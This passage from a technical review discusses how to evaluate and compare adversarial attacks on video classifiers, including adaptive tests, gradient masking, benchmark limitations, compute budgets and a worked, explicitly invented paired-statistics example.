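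In both adaptive and non-adaptive tests, researchers run the finished video through the defended model $f(P(\cdot))$. In a non-adaptive test, the attacker built the video for the undefended model, so the attack may fail simply because the defence disturbed it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls such tests "of very limited utility", because a real attacker may well learn how the defence works.

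Some defences have no usable gradient. JPEG compression, for example, rounds values, and rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The attacker can then run the real defence in the forward pass but compute the gradient as if the defence had returned its input unchanged, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

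Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these methods in *VideoPure* to test several defences on 101 UCF101 videos, with a budget of 4/255. Their own defence, also called VideoPure, uses a video diffusion model to produce several cleaned versions of a clip, then combines the classifier's predictions for them by vote. DiffPure is an earlier diffusion defence developed for images. The table shows the accuracy of NL, a convolutional network, against PGD, a standard iterative gradient attack.

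| Defence | Clean videos | Non-adaptive PGD | PGD with BPDA | EOT with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.9% | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 99% | 8.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Frame shuffling | 95% | 84.1% | 12.9% | 5.9% |
| DiffPure | 94% | 88.2% | 72.3% | 39.6% |
| VideoPure | 96% | 94.1% | 100% | 97.0% |

Frame shuffling appeared to be a strong defence in the non-adaptive test but nearly useless in the adaptive ones. JPEG compression gave no protection even in the non-adaptive test, where the attacker did not account for the defence.

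VideoPure's accuracy rose from 94.1% under the non-adaptive attack to 100% under the adaptive one, higher even than its accuracy on clean videos. Knowing the defence should never lower an attacker's success rate, because the attacker can always fall back on the non-adaptive attack. When Jiang and colleagues increased the attack from 4 to 16 steps, accuracy fell to 73.3% under the non-adaptive attack but stayed at 100% under the adaptive one. The adaptive attack was evidently following poor gradients. Carlini and colleagues list this kind of failure, called gradient masking, as a typical reason why a defence seems stronger than it is.

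Other attacks in the same experiment did better. Temporal translation, which averages gradients over shifted copies of the clip, reduced VideoPure's accuracy to 55.4% without taking the defence into account. Accuracy under the most successful attack is a safer guide than the paper's 85.9% average. VideoPure still beats DiffPure on this measure, 55.4% to 39.6%, though a better adaptive attack might lower either figure.

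Musso (2026) found a similar problem in a study of fake-video detectors. Detectors that use optical flow were more stable under attack than those that use colour, but this advantage disappeared when the flow was computed from the attacked frames.

VCR-Bench runs adaptive tests where the defence has a gradient or an approximation to one. But the published table does not mark which results are adaptive, so it is unclear whether the Korhonen attack collapsed under rotation because it is fragile or because it did not take the rotation into account.

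### What VCR-Bench cannot settle yet

One limit is precision. If a model classifies $n$ videos correctly and an attack fools it on a share $s$ of them, the 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

If an attack succeeds on 60% of 75 correctly classified videos, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. Reducing it to five points would take about 370 correctly classified videos, or roughly 490 videos in total at the same classifier accuracy. A set of 100 videos also covers at most a quarter of the dataset's 400 classes.

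Averaging over attacks reduces random error only a little, because every attack uses the same videos. TAdaFormer's five-point lead over TSM in success rate could therefore be due to chance, but its 12-point lead over every other model in robust accuracy is less likely to be.

VCR-Bench's published results are also limited in coverage. The defence results include only seven attacks, all gradient-based. The results by model probably leave out the black-box attacks too, since those have a cap of 200 iterations and no average in the results exceeds 20. The software includes C3D, I3D and SlowFast, but the published tables do not, although most earlier attack papers used at least one of them. Defence papers use them too. For example, Song, Zhong and Xue (2024) tested their defence SecVid on C3D and I3D. VCR-Bench's published results therefore can't be connected to the older ones through a common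 victim model.

VCR-Bench does not yet include a key-frame attack, so it cannot show whether altering selected frames works better than altering all of them. Its similarity scores sometimes conflict, and they do not measure flicker in the perturbation. The tests also use a single budget, and Plinskiy and colleagues acknowledge that larger budgets or longer attacks could change the rankings. Researchers can fill these gaps without rebuilding the framework, because it accepts new attacks, datasets and metrics. It already supports the UCF101 and Something-Something V2 datasets.

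### Matching the conditions

Researchers have spent longer studying how to compare attacks on image classifiers, and most of their advice also applies to video. Carlini and colleagues start with the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. For video, this means comparing targeted attacks only with other targeted attacks, and attacks that need the model's scores only with others that have the same scores. An attack that succeeds less often may still be more impressive if it needs less access to the model, which a single ranking would not show.

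The victim model must have the same weights in both tests, and its software must sample the same frames. If the attacker would not know the sampling in practice, researchers should start each clip at a random position and use the same positions for both attacks. As in transfer tests, they should save the altered videos and decode them again before the final classification.

Both attacks should run on every video in a list, fixed beforehand, of videos that the victim model classifies correctly. Failed attacks stay in the denominator of the success rate.

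### Curves instead of single numbers

A success rate at one budget is one point on a curve. If $d_i$ is the smallest perturbation with which an attack fools the model on video $i$, the whole curve is

$$S(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : d_i \le \epsilon\,\}$$

If the attack never succeeds on a video, $d_i$ is infinite, and the video lowers the curve at every budget. Some attacks already search for the smallest perturbation. For attacks with a fixed budget, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of budgets to find the smallest one that works.

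Curves matter because they can cross, which means a ranking can change with the budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked defended image classifiers at different budgets. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, 17 classifiers moved by at least five places under the $l_2$ norm. On ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two places under the $l_\infty$ norm. Rankings of attacks can change for the same reason.

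Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, summarise an image attack's whole curve in one number, called optimality. Let $\rho_a(\epsilon)$ be the model's robust accuracy under attack $a$, and let $A_a$ be the area under this curve up to a budget $\epsilon_0$. Then

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_0 - A_{*}}$$

where $\rho(0)$ is the clean accuracy. $A_{*}$ is the area for an ideal attack that uses, for each image, the smallest perturbation found by any attack in the benchmark. The budget $\epsilon_0$ is the point at which this ideal attack leaves no image correctly classified. An attack that always finds the smallest known perturbation scores 1, and one that never succeeds within $\epsilon_0$ scores 0. The score is relative, so a new attack that finds smaller perturbations lowers the scores of the old ones.

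The ideal attack counts a video as safe only if every individual attack failed on it. This gives a better estimate of a model's robustness than the average in VCR-Bench, because adding a weak attack cannot make the model look better. *RobustBench*, an established benchmark for image classifiers, also combines attacks. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four, and invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks in case AutoAttack overestimates how robust a defence is.

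### Equal effort for both attacks

An iteration takes much more computation in some attacks than in others, so Cinà and colleagues allow each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. Their software wraps the model, counts every pass and stops the attack at the limit. It returns the best altered image found, whereas many attack programs return the last one.

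In black-box tests, the equivalent is a curve of success against total queries, including those for selection and training, with the budget held fixed.

Scionis and colleagues show that giving every attack the same number of passes can still waste computation. Some attacks they tested needed only 100 to 200 passes, and continuing to 1,000 rarely improved the result. They therefore divide a fixed total of passes among the attacks according to how much each extra pass improves the result. This method suits testing a model's robustness, but comparing two attacks still requires the full curves.

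Baselines also need the same care as the new method. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found large differences between versions of the same attack. On CIFAR-10 under the $l_1$ norm, the original version of APGD scored 90.9% for optimality, but the version in a widely used library scored only 26%. By default, the library restarted the attack five times instead of once, which used up the allowance before the attack could try smaller perturbations. With no limit on the perturbation, both versions succeeded on almost every image, so a plain success rate would not have shown the difference.

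Video attacks are sensitive to settings too. Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, varied PGD's step size on a 3D convolutional network trained on UCF101. Only a narrow range of values produced a strong attack, and the best value grew with the budget:

$$\hat{\alpha} \approx 0.2\,(\epsilon+1)$$

With the budget and step size both measured in colour steps, Kinfu and Vidal's formula gives a step size of about 1.8 for a budget of 8. The usual rule for I-FGSM, according to Wang and colleagues' review of transfer attacks, is to divide the budget by the number of iterations. With 20 iterations, that gives a step size of 0.4, less than a quarter of the formula's value. The formula comes from one model and one dataset, so researchers should tune the step size rather than adopt the formula as a new default. They should give each attack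 the same number of trial settings and use separate videos for tuning.

### Similarity, including change over time

A comparison needs at least one measure of the total change, one of structure or perceived similarity, and one of change over time. The score of the worst frame is also useful.

If researchers align the perturbation with the video's motion before measuring flicker, they should estimate that motion from the clean video, because an attack could disturb an estimate made from the attacked video and so distort the flicker score. Jiang and colleagues suspect that temporal translation weakened VideoPure partly by distorting its motion estimate.

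Average distortion is easiest to interpret on the videos that both attacks fooled, and the number of those videos should appear next to it.

### An invented example

Suppose two black-box attacks run on the same 100 videos, all of which the victim model classifies correctly. Attack A alters all 16 frames of each video, while attack B selects four to alter. Both receive the model's top label and its probability, and each may use up to 10,000 queries. These figures are invented.

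At a budget of 8 colour steps, A fools the model on 60 videos and B on 72. Because the videos are the same, the results can be paired:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 54 | 6 |
| A fails | 18 | 22 |

The 54 videos that both attacks fooled and the 22 that neither fooled do not help to decide which is better. The remaining 24 do. If the attacks were equally good, each of these videos would be as likely to fall to A alone as to B alone, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, in either direction, is

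$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{24}{k}\frac{1}{2^{24}} \approx 0.023$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. At the usual threshold of 0.05, B's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% range for the difference is about 3 to 21 percentage points.

An unpaired test would treat the results as coming from two separate sets of 100 videos. It would give a $p$ of about 0.07 and a range from −1 to 25 points, so the same lead would look uncertain. Pairing helps here because the attacks mostly succeed on the same videos.

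The two success rates are not enough to run the test. If A alone had succeeded on 20 videos and B alone on 32, the rates would still be 60% and 72%, but $p$ would be about 0.13. Papers therefore need to publish the result for each video, which VCR-Bench already records.

The results change at other budgets. In the next table, MAP is measured over the whole clip, and flicker is the average change in the perturbation from one frame to the next after alignment. Both measures are in colour steps and use only the videos that both attacks fooled at that budget.

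| Budget | A: success | A: MAP | A: flicker | B: success | B: MAP | B: flicker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.75 | 0.2 | 14% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 46% | 1.5 | 0.45 | 38% | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 60% | 3.0 | 0.9 | 72% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 70% | 6.0 | 1.8 | 90% | 2.4 | 5.1 |

A leads at budgets of 2 and 4, and B leads at 8 and 16. A's lead at 4 might be due to chance. If only A succeeded on 14 videos and only B succeeded on 6, the paired test would give a $p$ of about 0.12. Researchers should choose the budget for the main test in advance, because testing every budget and reporting the best one makes a chance result more likely.

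A trade-off plot shows the success rate on the vertical axis and a measure of the perturbation on the horizontal axis, with one point for each budget. An attack is clearly better if its curve is higher at every value of that measure. When the measure is MAP, B's curve is higher throughout because B leaves 12 of the 16 frames untouched. A's curve is higher over the whole range that A covers when the measure is flicker. At a flicker of 1.8, A fools the model on 70% of videos, compared with about 51% for B, interpolated between its points. Only B exceeds 70%, and it needs a flicker of at least 2.6.

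The number of queries an attack makes to the model is a third measure for comparison. Suppose that at a budget of 8, A has fooled the model on 41 videos after 500 queries and B on only 12, because B is still testing frames. By 10,000 queries, B has fooled it on 72 videos and A on 60. An attacker who has few queries or has to avoid flicker would choose A, while one who has plenty of queries and wants to alter as little of the clip as possible would choose B.
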